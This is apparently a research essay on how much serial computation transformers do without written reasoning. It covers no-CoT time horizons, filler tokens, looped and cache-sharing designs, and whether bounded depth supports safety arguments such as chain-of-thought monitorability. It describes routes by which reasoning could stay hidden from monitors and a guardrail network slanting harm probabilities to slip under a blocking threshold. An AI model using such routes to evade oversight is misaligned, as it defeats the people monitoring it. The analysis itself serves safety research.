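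Leaving graphs with overlong paths out of the training data fixes the problem, but leaving out too many graphs can keep a network from learning to solve chains it could handle. Ye and colleagues tested this with one-layer networks, which can handle paths of up to three steps. A network trained on paths of up to two steps solved test chains of size 2 but not size 3. One trained on paths of up to four steps struggled with both sizes. Only a limit of three steps gave good results on both, though a small share of overlong paths in the training data did no harm.

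A deeper network needs longer training examples before its extra depth helps. Merrill and Sabharwal likewise had to lengthen their sequences gradually before networks learned to track shuffles of five objects. Nobody can sort a large language model's training text by the depth each sentence requires, so the model probably contains a mixture of algorithms and rules of thumb.

### The no-CoT time horizon

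Researchers can't yet read most of these algorithms from a large model's weights, so they measure which tasks the model can do without a chain of thought (CoT), the intermediate reasoning that a model writes and then reads back. The no-CoT time horizon is how long humans take to do tasks that a model solves with a 50% success rate without a CoT.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, reports this horizon for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). Their full paper, *Think Fast* (June 2026), uses 43 benchmarks on mathematics, coding, knowledge, software tool use, and safety-related skills such as hiding messages in ordinary text. A September 2026 follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, reused 37 of these benchmarks, which contain about 29,000 questions.

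The researchers wrote separate instructions for each benchmark and restricted the output format to prevent written reasoning. The headline figure for GPT-5.5 comes from 32 benchmarks with short answers, usually a single token, so the model usually has to find the answer in the forward pass that follows the question. The other benchmarks require longer outputs or several rounds of tool use.

The human time for a question is the average time a person with a calculator, paper and pencil needs to solve it. Ward and colleagues used existing data for some benchmarks, ran small trials for others, and had the language model Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the times for the rest from human examples.

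The researchers also measured each question's difficulty by how much reasoning OpenAI's small model o3-mini had to write to answer it. The model attempted each question eight times, and the researchers used the length of the shortest successful attempt. If all eight attempts failed, they dropped the question from this measure.

For each model, they then fitted a curve to the success rates. If t is the human time for a question, the probability of success is

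p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

where h is the time horizon and s determines how quickly success declines as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half.

GPT-5.5 has a horizon of about three minutes (95% interval 50 seconds to 62 minutes), or about 1,500 of o3-mini's reasoning tokens. The horizon in minutes has doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% interval 167 to 691 days). Measured in tokens, it has doubled every 437 days (interval 341 to 571 days).

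At 373 days per doubling, three minutes would become 23 minutes after three years, or nine minutes and 4.7 hours at the two ends of the interval. The central estimate changes little when the researchers drop any single model or use only questions with measured human times. By subject area, the doubling time ranges from 246 to 387 days.

An earlier study found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks in which models may write out their reasoning. The two trends diverged after GPT-4. According to Ward and colleagues, this is because most of the progress since then has come from written reasoning.

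Depth has grown much more slowly than either horizon. By Sheffield and colleagues' projection, it increases by only about a fifth in the time the no-CoT horizon takes to double. Newer models also have more weights, better training data and different training methods, so this doesn't mean that adding a fifth more layers to a given model would double its horizon. Separating the effect of depth from these other influences would require training models that differ only in depth.

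### GPT-6 Astra

The September follow-up tested OpenAI's newer model GPT-6 Astra on 31 short-answer benchmarks and six that require longer outputs. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and its accuracy averaged 19.5 percentage points higher.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids) | 28% | 92% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
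| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (a number puzzle like sudoku, with sums) | 3% | 15% |

Part of the difference may come from the testing method. The researchers gave Astra a new system prompt telling it to answer from immediate recall and stop, and found that this prompt helped. They also sampled one answer per question from Astra and eight from GPT-5.5.

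Astra's time horizon is much harder to estimate because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks on which it could fail. The estimate therefore depends on how the researchers deal with the missing tasks.

| Benchmarks used | Estimated horizon |
|---|---|
| The 31 short-answer benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| The same, plus ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, all failed | 18.7 minutes |
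| The short-answer benchmarks without those that Astra has nearly solved | 9.2 minutes |

The first estimate is unstable because the fitted curve is almost flat. Its s is 0.276, so success falls from 80% on one-minute tasks to 50% on 2.5-hour tasks. A rise in success from 50% to 55% would therefore double the estimated horizon. The 95% interval for this estimate starts at 13 minutes and has no meaningful upper end.

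One commenter on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* objected to the imaginary benchmarks because nobody knows whether Astra would fail every task of two hours or more, and the existing data would fit a 60% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. The commenter would prefer to conclude that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes. One of the researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail some long ones. The median estimate ranges from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours when between one and 20 imaginary benchmarks of various lengths are used.

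The researchers judge that the figure is between eight minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Growth from three minutes to 15–40 minutes would have taken 2.4 to 3.8 years on the earlier trend, whose data end in April 2026. The improvement on individual benchmarks is strong evidence that Astra does more without written reasoning than GPT-5.5, but the imaginary failures largely determine the upper end of the range.

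Fortune (2026) describes reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, running the same layers more than once for each token. OpenAI replied that it had limited its use of this design. Since Astra differs from its predecessors in architecture as well as in size and training, its results can't simply be treated as continuing a trend for ordinary transformers.

### Horizons in mathematics and in a mixed suite

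*Think Fast* extends earlier research by Ryan Greenblatt, one of its authors. Some other studies measure a horizon on mathematics alone, which is narrower than the paper's figure for many kinds of task. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated Astra's horizon on mathematics at 30 minutes. In the September follow-up, the median estimate for the competition mathematics benchmark was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41. These two results agree well, but neither is much evidence about other tasks.

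The follow-up could fit a usable horizon to 16 of the 37 benchmarks individually. The median estimates range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage from an agent's actions. The middle of these 16 values is about four minutes, but they exclude the benchmarks that Astra has nearly solved. A combined horizon averages over very different abilities, so it changes with the choice of benchmarks, even for the same model.

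### Questions that chain facts

A more direct way to test serial computation is to ask questions in which each fact depends on the one before. For example, to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model has to find the year first. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* They warn that a model can also answer correctly by guessing a frequent answer, or because the actress and the country appeared together in its training text, so they leave out questions whose first and last items may have appeared together.

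Invented facts rule out such shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other real. So training a model on two facts doesn't by itself enable it to combine them in one pass. But real facts appear in many more training contexts than invented ones, so these failures may understate what a model can do with real facts.

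Subramani wrote 24 new questions, most of them chains of natural facts, for Astra and the earlier OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model answered every question at least 20 times, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens. Four questions ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and these four questions differ only in how they describe the city.

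| Description of the city | Lookups needed | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest downstream on the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Missing knowledge can't easily explain the fall to 20% at the last step, because Einstein's birthplace is very well known and Astra completes the rest of the chain 62% of the time when the question names Ulm. Subramani puts Astra's limit at about four or five lookups and Sol's at two or three, but notes that the counts in the post's graphs may be off by one.

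A network with 100 layers could spend 16 layers on each of six lookups, so the number of layers alone doesn't explain the limit either. A likely obstacle is where the network stores its facts. If the second lookup finishes in a layer after the one that stores the fact needed for the third, the network can't retrieve that fact in the same pass. A construction could avoid this by storing copies of each fact in many layers, but the copies take up weights and training may not produce them. Subramani suspects that Astra does better because its repeated layers give it several chances to retrieve a fact. The experiment doesn't test this, since Astra also differs from Sol in other ways.

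Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly on the lookup-chain benchmark from *Think Fast*, with chains of up to ten lookups. Performance on chains thus depends heavily on the kind of lookup. For example, if a prompt lists all the links of a chain, a network could follow ten links in four rounds by repeatedly doubling the distance covered.

### Filler tokens

Another test adds filler tokens, such as a row of dots or numbers, between the question and the answer. These correspond to the padding tokens in the theorems, so in an ordinary transformer they allow more parallel computation but add no layers.

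*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) cites experiments in which two early commercial models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well with and without filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. It also cautions that the lack of improvement might not reflect a limit of the architecture and that larger models might behave differently.

Astra's results support that warning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests that added the numbers from 1 to N after each question. Accuracy on competition mathematics was 77.1% without the added numbers, and it rose by 2.1 percentage points with ten numbers, 9.5 with 100 and 12.4 with 500. The gain had stopped growing by 1,000 numbers, when it was 11.6 points. On a hashing benchmark, accuracy was 20.4% without the added numbers and rose by up to 4.5 points with them.

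On mathematics, the 500 filler numbers eliminated more than half of Astra's errors. If filler leaves the number of serial steps unchanged in Astra too, a lack of depth didn't cause the errors that disappeared. The extra positions may have let the network run several approaches in parallel, though the experiment doesn't show how it used them.

Filler doesn't help on every task. On 106 numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler numbers lowered accuracy by 14.2 points, from 92.5% to 78.3%. On the chains of lookups and several other benchmarks, Astra was already nearly perfect, so there was little room for improvement.

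### Errors in both directions

Memorization makes a model look better at reasoning than it is. If a question and its answer were in the training data, the model can answer a 30-minute problem with a single lookup. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that some of their benchmarks test factual recall, but think enough questions require reasoning. They keep their datasets private to keep them out of future models' training data. Subramani at first suspected that OpenAI had trained Astra on the mathematics problems used to measure its horizon. Astra then succeeded on newly written questions, which made this less likely to explain its general improvement, but the mathematics problems may still have been in its training data.

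Unnatural prompting has the opposite effect. Developers train reasoning models to think in writing before they answer, so a prompt that demands an immediate answer differs from what they were trained on. Weak elicitation, a failure to find the instructions that bring out a model's full ability, also lowers the score. This effect can be large. Adding filler to the standard test raised Astra's mathematics accuracy by 12 points with the same weights.

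An answer longer than one token leaves room for reasoning, which raises the score. A program, for instance, can contain intermediate results that the model reads back as it continues. This is a reason to rely mainly on the short-answer benchmarks when assessing what a model can compute in one pass.

Choosing which questions to count can also distort the result. Ward and colleagues drop questions that o3-mini never solves from the token measure, and they report that models without written reasoning rarely solve those questions either. Dropping them therefore removes mostly failures, which probably makes the token horizon too long. Such an effect can be large. Adding imaginary failures reduced Astra's time horizon from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes.

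Ward and colleagues describe their measure as a lower bound on how much a model can reason without revealing it. This is correct with respect to prompting and elicitation. It is less certain for benchmarks that the model may have partly memorised, because the model may succeed on them without the reasoning a human would need.

### Why minutes don't convert into serial steps

A person does most of a task one item at a time, while a network can handle many items at once. Adding 1,000 numbers on a calculator takes a person 50 minutes at three seconds per number, but a network that adds numbers in pairs needs only ten rounds. Conversely, Subramani thinks a person who knows the relevant facts could answer the questions about the inventor's surname in less than two minutes. Astra often fails on the longer of these questions, although its estimated horizon on mathematics is about half an hour.

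Astra's horizons of 15 seconds and 2.6 hours differ by a factor of more than 600, yet both come from the same network with the same weights. Converting horizons to depth at any fixed number of steps per minute would imply that the network is more than 600 times deeper for one task than for the other.

Comparing models leads to the same conclusion. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. GPT-4 came out about three years before GPT-5.5, so on the trend GPT-4's horizon would have been about 22 seconds. A horizon of 15 to 40 minutes for Astra would be roughly 40 to 110 times as long. If the statement about depth is correct, more serial steps can account for at most a factor of two of that increase, unless the horizon grows much faster than depth. The rest would have to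 come from better algorithms, more stored knowledge and more parallel work.

Reasoning tokens are no better as a unit, because written reasoning contains repetitions, checks and connecting words as well as necessary steps, and o3-mini may derive step by step what a larger model has memorized. If all 1,500 o3-mini tokens in GPT-5.5's horizon were necessary steps in a chain, a network with 100 layers would have to perform 15 of them per layer.

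## Accounting for computation beyond one forward pass

A bound on one forward pass limits a whole system only if nothing else in the system adds serial steps. Chain of thought adds visible steps, because the model takes its own earlier output as input. Some newer designs also repeat layers within a pass or carry internal vectors from one token to the next, which adds steps that don't appear in the text.

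### Written reasoning

When a model writes a token, the result of its last layer becomes an input to its first layer, so a chain of dependent steps can run through all the layers once per token. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, the chain can be up to a million steps long. After every 100 steps, though, it has to pass through a written token, which carries at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 129,280 entries.

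The cached keys and values of earlier positions don't lengthen the hidden part of the chain. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call these results "depth-frozen" because only higher layers can read what a given layer has computed. A chain that doesn't pass through the written tokens therefore has at most 100 layer steps, however long the text is.

Applying SHA-1 500 times shows how little information each written token carries to later passes. If each layer computes one round, a 100-layer model finishes one application per pass. The 160-bit result takes ten tokens to write down, even at 16 bits per token. All 500 applications therefore take about 5,000 tokens, and in nine of every ten passes the model only writes out more of a result it already has.

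### What the chain-of-thought theorems add

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that a transformer that writes about log n tokens stays within TC0, or within AC0 if its precision is constant. Their TC0 result assumes numbers without exponents, but the main argument works with any TC0 bound on a single pass. A circuit checks every possible chain of thought in parallel, testing whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one chain passes, and the circuit outputs that chain's answer. There are only polynomially many chains of length log n, so the circuit keeps polynomial size and constant depth.

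For a million-token input, the chain would have 20 tokens. With 129,280 possible tokens, there are about 10^102 such chains, so nobody could build this circuit. A real model can still gain a lot from 20 tokens. The circuit with 1,000 levels of 64 gates needs 334 layers in one pass. If all its levels have the same wiring, a 61-layer model can spread the work over six passes by writing down the latest level's 64 bits at the end of each of the first five. Each set takes four tokens, so 20 tokens are enough.

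*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) covers longer chains. Its own upper bound for log n tokens is the class L, a looser limit than TC0, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which so few tokens would help. With a number of tokens proportional to n, a transformer can recognise every regular language. With n² tokens it can decide whether a path of one-way links connects one node to another, and with polynomially many it can solve exactly the problems in P.

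In the proof, a transformer simulates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. For each step, the transformer writes a token that records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To work out the next step, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the machine's current place on the tape. It then finds the latest token that records a write to that place and reads the symbol. The construction needs idealised attention, normalization of selected parts of a vector and attention heads that ignore the current token position.

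Li and colleagues use one token for each gate of a circuit. The position encodings specify which earlier values to combine, and each new token is the output of the next gate. The model can therefore evaluate any circuit of polynomial size, whatever its depth, using polynomially many tokens. Because the encodings may differ freely for each input length, the class of problems solvable this way is nonuniform and even includes the unary halting problem.

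Neither construction uses a real model efficiently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about 10^11 operations per token, but at one gate or machine step per token it could carry out only about a million steps before its window was full. A method that must write n² tokens for an input of n tokens works only up to 1,023 input tokens, the same limit as with padding. Kolaitis and Sengupta also list the result that unbounded chains of thought can simulate any Turing machine, but a model with a capped window cannot produce an unbounded chain.

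Li and colleagues also tested whether intermediate steps help because the network reads them back or only because they give it more to learn from. They trained some small transformers to output every intermediate result without reading any back, and others to write the results and use them. One task was to square a number repeatedly, each time keeping the remainder after division by a prime. Starting from 2 with the prime 997, the results are 4, 16, 256 and 731. Reading the results back always helped on this task, on circuits and on shuffles of five objects, and it helped shallow networks most. Without it, accuracy on the shuffles was mostly about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions.

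### Longer chains than in training

These theorems concern which weights exist. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* examines whether a network trained on short chains of thought will also produce correct longer ones. It builds on C-RASP, the counting language that Huang and colleagues used to predict length generalization. If a C-RASP program can generate a correct chain of thought for a yes-or-no problem, then the problem is in TC0. So with a fixed vocabulary and standard position encodings, the guarantee of length generalization covers no problem outside TC0, even though chains of thought can in principle solve much harder problems.

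The paper proves that, for a problem outside TC0, generalization must fail for infinitely many training lengths under some rule that sets how much longer test inputs are than training inputs. That rule could require test inputs far longer than any context window, so the theorem doesn't predict failure at, say, twice the training length.

Two operations are difficult for a network simulating a Turing machine: copying arbitrary strings and finding the most recent value of a tape cell. One way to avoid both is to change what the model writes. Each cell gets its own "signpost" token as a name, and the chain of thought records changes such as "from a to b" instead of only the new value. The network can then find the current value by counting. If a cell starts as a and changes to b, back to a and again to b, it has entered b twice and left it once, so its value is b. With this format, length generalization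 is provably possible for any Turing machine, and the chain's length is proportional to the machine's running time.

The proof needs a vocabulary that grows with the problem. V4-Pro could name at most 129,280 cells with single tokens. Any further cells would need names of several tokens, which might bring back the difficulty of copying strings. In experiments, transformers trained from scratch did not extend their chains of thought to longer inputs for parity, Boolean formulas or shuffles. Signposts and the record of changes helped, as did similar formats in existing models with 7 to 70 billion weights.

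### Padding

Filler tokens add no serial steps because they are fixed in advance, so the model can process all positions in parallel at each layer. With 10,000 dots after the question, a 100-layer model still runs 100 layers in sequence.

In *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, London and Kanade (2025) let each filler token represent a gate or a wire of a circuit. The wire tokens copy the values of earlier gates in one layer, and the gate tokens combine those values in the next. Two layers therefore evaluate one level of the circuit, however many gates that level has. Like Svete and colleagues' construction, this one covers all of AC0 at constant precision and all of TC0 at logarithmic precision.

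London and Kanade also prove that padding lets constant-precision transformers solve more problems. Without padding, circuits of one fixed polynomial size can simulate every such transformer. Some problems in AC0 need larger circuits, so unpadded transformers cannot solve them. This proof allows a different network for each input length. For uniform families, London and Kanade prove a gain only at a fixed depth and with up to 2^((log n)^c) filler tokens, where n is the input length and c is a constant. For c = 2 and a million-token input, this is about 10^120 tokens.

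Padding can't replace depth in general. London and Kanade prove that, for any number of layers, transformers with some larger number of layers can solve problems that the shallower ones can't solve with any polynomial amount of padding. In their experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity with filler tokens but apparently couldn't learn it without them.

### Looped models

A looped model runs some of its layers several times before it writes a token. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a September 2026 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a four-layer network that runs its second and third layers three times. The order is 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 4, so the model runs eight layer steps with the weights of four layers.

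A transformer that loops a fixed number of times is equivalent to an ordinary transformer in which some layers share weights, so it stays in TC0. The class changes only if the number of loops grows with the input length n. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, transformers with polynomial padding that repeat a block about (log n)^d times can solve all the problems in TC^d and no others. TC^d is defined like TC0, but its circuits may have depth proportional to (log n)^d. With d = 1, the class includes formula evaluation and graph connectivity.

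At a million tokens, log n loops is about 20 loops. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post, describes a research model called Huginn that trained with up to 32 loops and could run with 64. So a model with a fixed loop count can already exceed log n at any practical length. The post also gives lower counts for newer models, with four loops for Ouro and two for Loopie, the largest of these newer models. These two figures come from a literature summary that an AI model wrote for the post's author.

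Adding a layer gives a model new weights, which can store more facts and procedures, while repeating a layer only applies the existing weights again.

### The reports about Astra

According to Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026), the technology publication The Information was the first to report that Astra uses such loops, on 1 September 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation graph is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that he also promised more details of the architecture. A week after the first report, Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, still treated the architecture as rumour.

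If Pachocki's statement is right, Astra, counting its loops, is at most as deep as an ordinary transformer with twice GPT-4's layers. *The Specter Of Neuralese* illustrates this with 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but both figures are guesses. The forum post's figure of three or four loops for Astra is also a guess.

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of *Think Fast*, objected that the statement would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set to a low depth. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra with far more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, and whether it would then perform better. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, because making it deeper means adding layers and training them. Huginn, a looped model, can work with more loops than it usually had in training. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra can too, so a bound on its depth holds only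 for a stated loop count.

### Hidden chains through a shared cache

A limit on loops per token doesn't always limit the hidden chain's length, because that also depends on how the model caches keys and values. In the simplest design, every loop has its own cache. The third loop at one token reads only what the third loop stored at earlier tokens, so cached information never returns to an earlier loop.

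Separate caches take up a lot of memory, and some designs let loops share them. Huginn's developers describe a cache with a fixed number of slots that later loops overwrite. Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. The first five loops fill slots 1 to 5, and then loop 6 overwrites slot 1. A long calculation could take this route:

1. At token 1, it runs through loops 1 to 5, and loop 6 stores the result in slot 1.
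2. At token 2, loop 1 reads that slot. The calculation goes through loops 1 to 5 again, and loop 6 stores the new result in token 2's slot 1.
3. At token 3, loop 1 reads token 2's slot 1, and the pattern continues.

The path goes through five loops at one token, then starts again from the first loop at the next token. If the repeated block has four layers, 1,000 tokens allow a chain of about 20,000 layer steps, although no token goes through the block more than ten times. The text doesn't have to contain any of the intermediate results.

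This route exists while the model generates text, because each token finishes all its loops before the next one starts. When the model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel, loop 1 runs at every position before loop 6 runs at any, so the route does not exist. In his statement, Pachocki did not describe Astra's cache or say whether he measured depth for one token or for a whole response. The two measurements of hidden depth would agree with separate caches, but could differ enormously with a shared cache.

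### Feeding the last layer back

Wang and colleagues build a direct route from the top of the network to the bottom. In their full-bandwidth transformer, from August 2026, the next input combines the written token with the whole vector that produced it:

input = (W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e)

Here h is the last layer's vector at the previous position and e is the embedding of the token just written. W_H and W_G are learned matrices, σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The token therefore determines how much of each entry is kept.

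As Wang and colleagues point out, this feedback adds no asymptotic depth during generation. With L layers and T tokens, the longest chain has about T·L layer steps with or without it. But the feedback lets the chain carry information from one token's computation to the next without writing it as text. In V4-Pro, the vector would carry 114,688 bits, more than 6,000 times as many as a token. In the SHA-1 example, the model could pass on each 160-bit result directly, so it would need about 500 tokens instead of 5,000.

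The next table compares the additions for a model with 100 layers.

| Addition | Longest chain in layer steps | Longest chain outside the text |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 filler tokens | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 written tokens | 1 million | 100 |
| 10,000 written tokens, all layers looped four times, separate caches | 4 million | 400 |
| 10,000 written tokens with feedback from the last layer | 1 million | 1 million |

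The last figure is what the design permits, but the trained models probably use much less. Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion weights, which matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. To keep training parallel, they ran the whole network over each text up to three times, feeding the vectors from each run into the next. Running it more than three times changed neither the vectors nor the prediction error. If the models relied on much longer hidden chains for these texts, the extra runs should have made a difference.

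*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) goes further by letting a layer also read the outputs of the same layer and deeper layers at the previous position.

### DiffusionGemma

Google's DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them in each round. It passes the current tokens and one vector per position to the next round. Each vector is an average of all token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities the model gives the tokens at that position.

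*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on. If the vectors count as opaque, 48 rounds form a hidden chain 28.6 times as deep as a pass of Gemma 4. If everything between rounds counts as readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. The two published counts imply that each additional round adds 12,435 steps. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds, which gives a ratio of about 8 to 10 if the vectors are opaque.

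To find out whether the vectors are readable, the researchers kept only the eight most probable tokens at each position and made the rest uninformative. The model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. It did as well again when they instead kept only tokens with a probability above 3%. So the model seems to need only a short list of likely tokens and their weights from the vectors.

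The researchers then looked at these guesses in responses to 800 user prompts. Most of the tokens above 3% matched or resembled the final token at the same position, or matched a nearby one. Many tokens in the lists of eight had no clear meaning, mainly because the model often already gave its first choice a high probability and the other seven were arbitrary. This supports the lower ratio for DiffusionGemma as Google trained it. The researchers warn that different training, such as extensive reinforcement learning on final answers, could make a future model's vectors much harder to interpret.

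## Judging safety arguments that rest on bounded depth

Two reassuring arguments in AI safety rest on the limited depth of a forward pass. According to the hidden-planner argument, a network in TC0 can't contain a hidden agent that makes plans of its own. According to the visible-reasoning argument, a model must write down any long chain of reasoning, so people can look for bad intentions in the text. Both arguments go from a claim about inputs of growing length to a claim about one particular network. Writing them out as numbered premises makes it easier to find that step and see what remains without it.

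### The hidden-planner argument

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system called Scientist AI that would answer questions without pursuing goals. One component generates theories to explain observations. The other, the inference machine, is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and outputs the probability that the answer is correct. This network retains nothing between queries.

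The proposal's case for safety rests mainly on how the system is trained. The training objective has a single correct probability for each query, so a perfectly trained network could not choose a different answer to influence the world. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real network will only approximate this optimum, and that agency might still emerge in subtle ways.

Someone might try to rule out a hidden agent by arguing from depth instead. If the inference machine is a transformer, the argument would go like this:

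1. The inference machine computes each probability in one forward pass with a fixed number of layers.
2. Transformers with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0.
3. Planning is complete for P, so it lies outside TC0 unless TC0 = P.
4. Therefore the inference machine can't plan.
5. A hidden agent would have to plan.
6. Therefore the inference machine contains no hidden agent.

The fourth step moves from an asymptotic result to a claim about finite inputs. Premises 2 and 3 imply only that a fixed transformer fails on some planning problems at infinitely many input lengths, and all of those lengths may exceed the model's maximum input length.

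### How much planning fits

Premise 3 is true of one kind of planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis on Markov decision processes, which are planning problems whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Each problem has states, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and rewards. The planner looks for the actions with the highest expected total reward.

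The standard method works backwards from the last step. If V(u) is the best expected total from state u with some number of steps left, the best total from state s with one more step left is

V′(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + Σᵤ P(u | s, a) · V(u) ]

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and P(u | s, a) is the probability that this action leads to state u. Each round needs the values from the round before.

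Merging rounds in pairs, as in state tracking, doesn't work well here because the best action depends on values that haven't been computed yet. With ten states and two actions, merging two steps may leave 2,048 alternatives to compare for each starting state, and merging three steps may leave about two million. If the outcome of every action is certain, however, the merged record only has to contain the best total reward between each pair of states, which is 100 numbers for ten states. A million steps then take 20 rounds. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that this deterministic version is easy to solve in parallel, so premise 3 doesn't apply to it.

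A network of realistic size can plan in one pass even when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose its weights contain a complete description of an environment with two actions per state. One feed-forward step can then carry out a full round of the formula with three units per state, because max(x, y) = y + max(x − y, 0) and feed-forward units already set negative values to zero. If we ignore normalization, a network with 100 layers and a width of 7,168 could plan almost 100 steps ahead in an environment with about 7,000 states.

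Many planning problems also give less weight to later rewards. If each step counts 10% less than the one before, a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 1/30,000 of an immediate one, so ignoring rewards beyond that point hardly changes the plan. The class also doesn't exclude selective search, such as the short look-ahead that researchers found in chess networks.

### Plans and preferences stored in the weights

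A network may not need to plan when it answers a query. In the environment with 7,000 states, a fixed plan is a table that gives one action for each state, which takes 7,000 bits to store. Finding the best table may take a very long computation, but a network with the table in its weights can look up an action in a single layer. Training can produce such a table without anyone writing it down, for example by repeatedly rewarding actions that led to success.

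A preference needs even less depth. Bengio and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. One of their examples is a classifier that gives one class twice as much weight as another. Suppose the inference machine should report a 20% probability that an action is harmful, but it gives double weight to "harmless". It will then report

0.2 / (0.2 + 2 · 0.8) ≈ 11%.

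If the operators block every action with a probability of harm above 15%, they will allow this one. The distortion takes a multiplication and a division, which are both in TC0.

The proposal also relies on the lack of persistent state, because a goal-directed system has to keep track of which goal it has chosen. But the weights persist between queries and can store a fixed preference. Without memory, the network can't keep track of how far it has got with a plan. Even this limit disappears if someone builds an agent around the network. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask the system what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then carry out the answers. The depth of one pass doesn't limit such a series of queries.

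This argument also conflicts with one of the system's intended uses. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to be a guardrail that checks other AIs' actions, and they require a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks. To judge whether an action will lead to harm, the guardrail must often anticipate what a capable planner would do next. A network too shallow to represent any plan would be bad at this. The designers need a network that can predict plans without preferring their outcomes, and depth doesn't distinguish prediction from preference.

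The strongest version that survives is much narrower:

1. The inference machine has L layers and carries nothing over between queries.
2. A particular plan depends on details that appear only in the query, so training can't have stored it in advance.
3. Working out the plan takes more dependent steps than L layers can perform, and no way of merging or approximating those steps fits in the network.
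4. Therefore the network doesn't work out this plan while answering the query.

For most plans, the only support for premise 3 is that nobody knows a suitable method. The conclusion covers long plans improvised in response to a query, but not short look-ahead, stored rules or slanted probabilities, which are more plausible forms for a hidden preference to take in such a system.

### The visible-reasoning argument

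The best-known statement of the visible-reasoning argument comes from Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth to make it precise. Its steps are:

1. In a transformer, the result of a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token.
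2. Therefore a chain of dependent steps too long for one forward pass must go through written tokens.
3. Sufficiently difficult tasks require such chains.
4. The most severe harms require difficult tasks, such as planning ahead and avoiding detection.
5. By default, people can understand what the model writes.
6. Therefore someone who reads the chain of thought can notice when a model is preparing such a harm.

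The first two premises describe how an ordinary transformer is wired. They hold at every input length and don't depend on TC0, so this argument is much stronger than the one about hidden planners. But they can fail for other designs. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a forum post, makes this point about looped models whose loops share a cache. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add the case of a model that saves internal vectors in a memory and reads them again in later queries. Such a model could keep processing the same vectors for as long as it stays in use, so its number of layers, width and text length don't limit the hidden chain.

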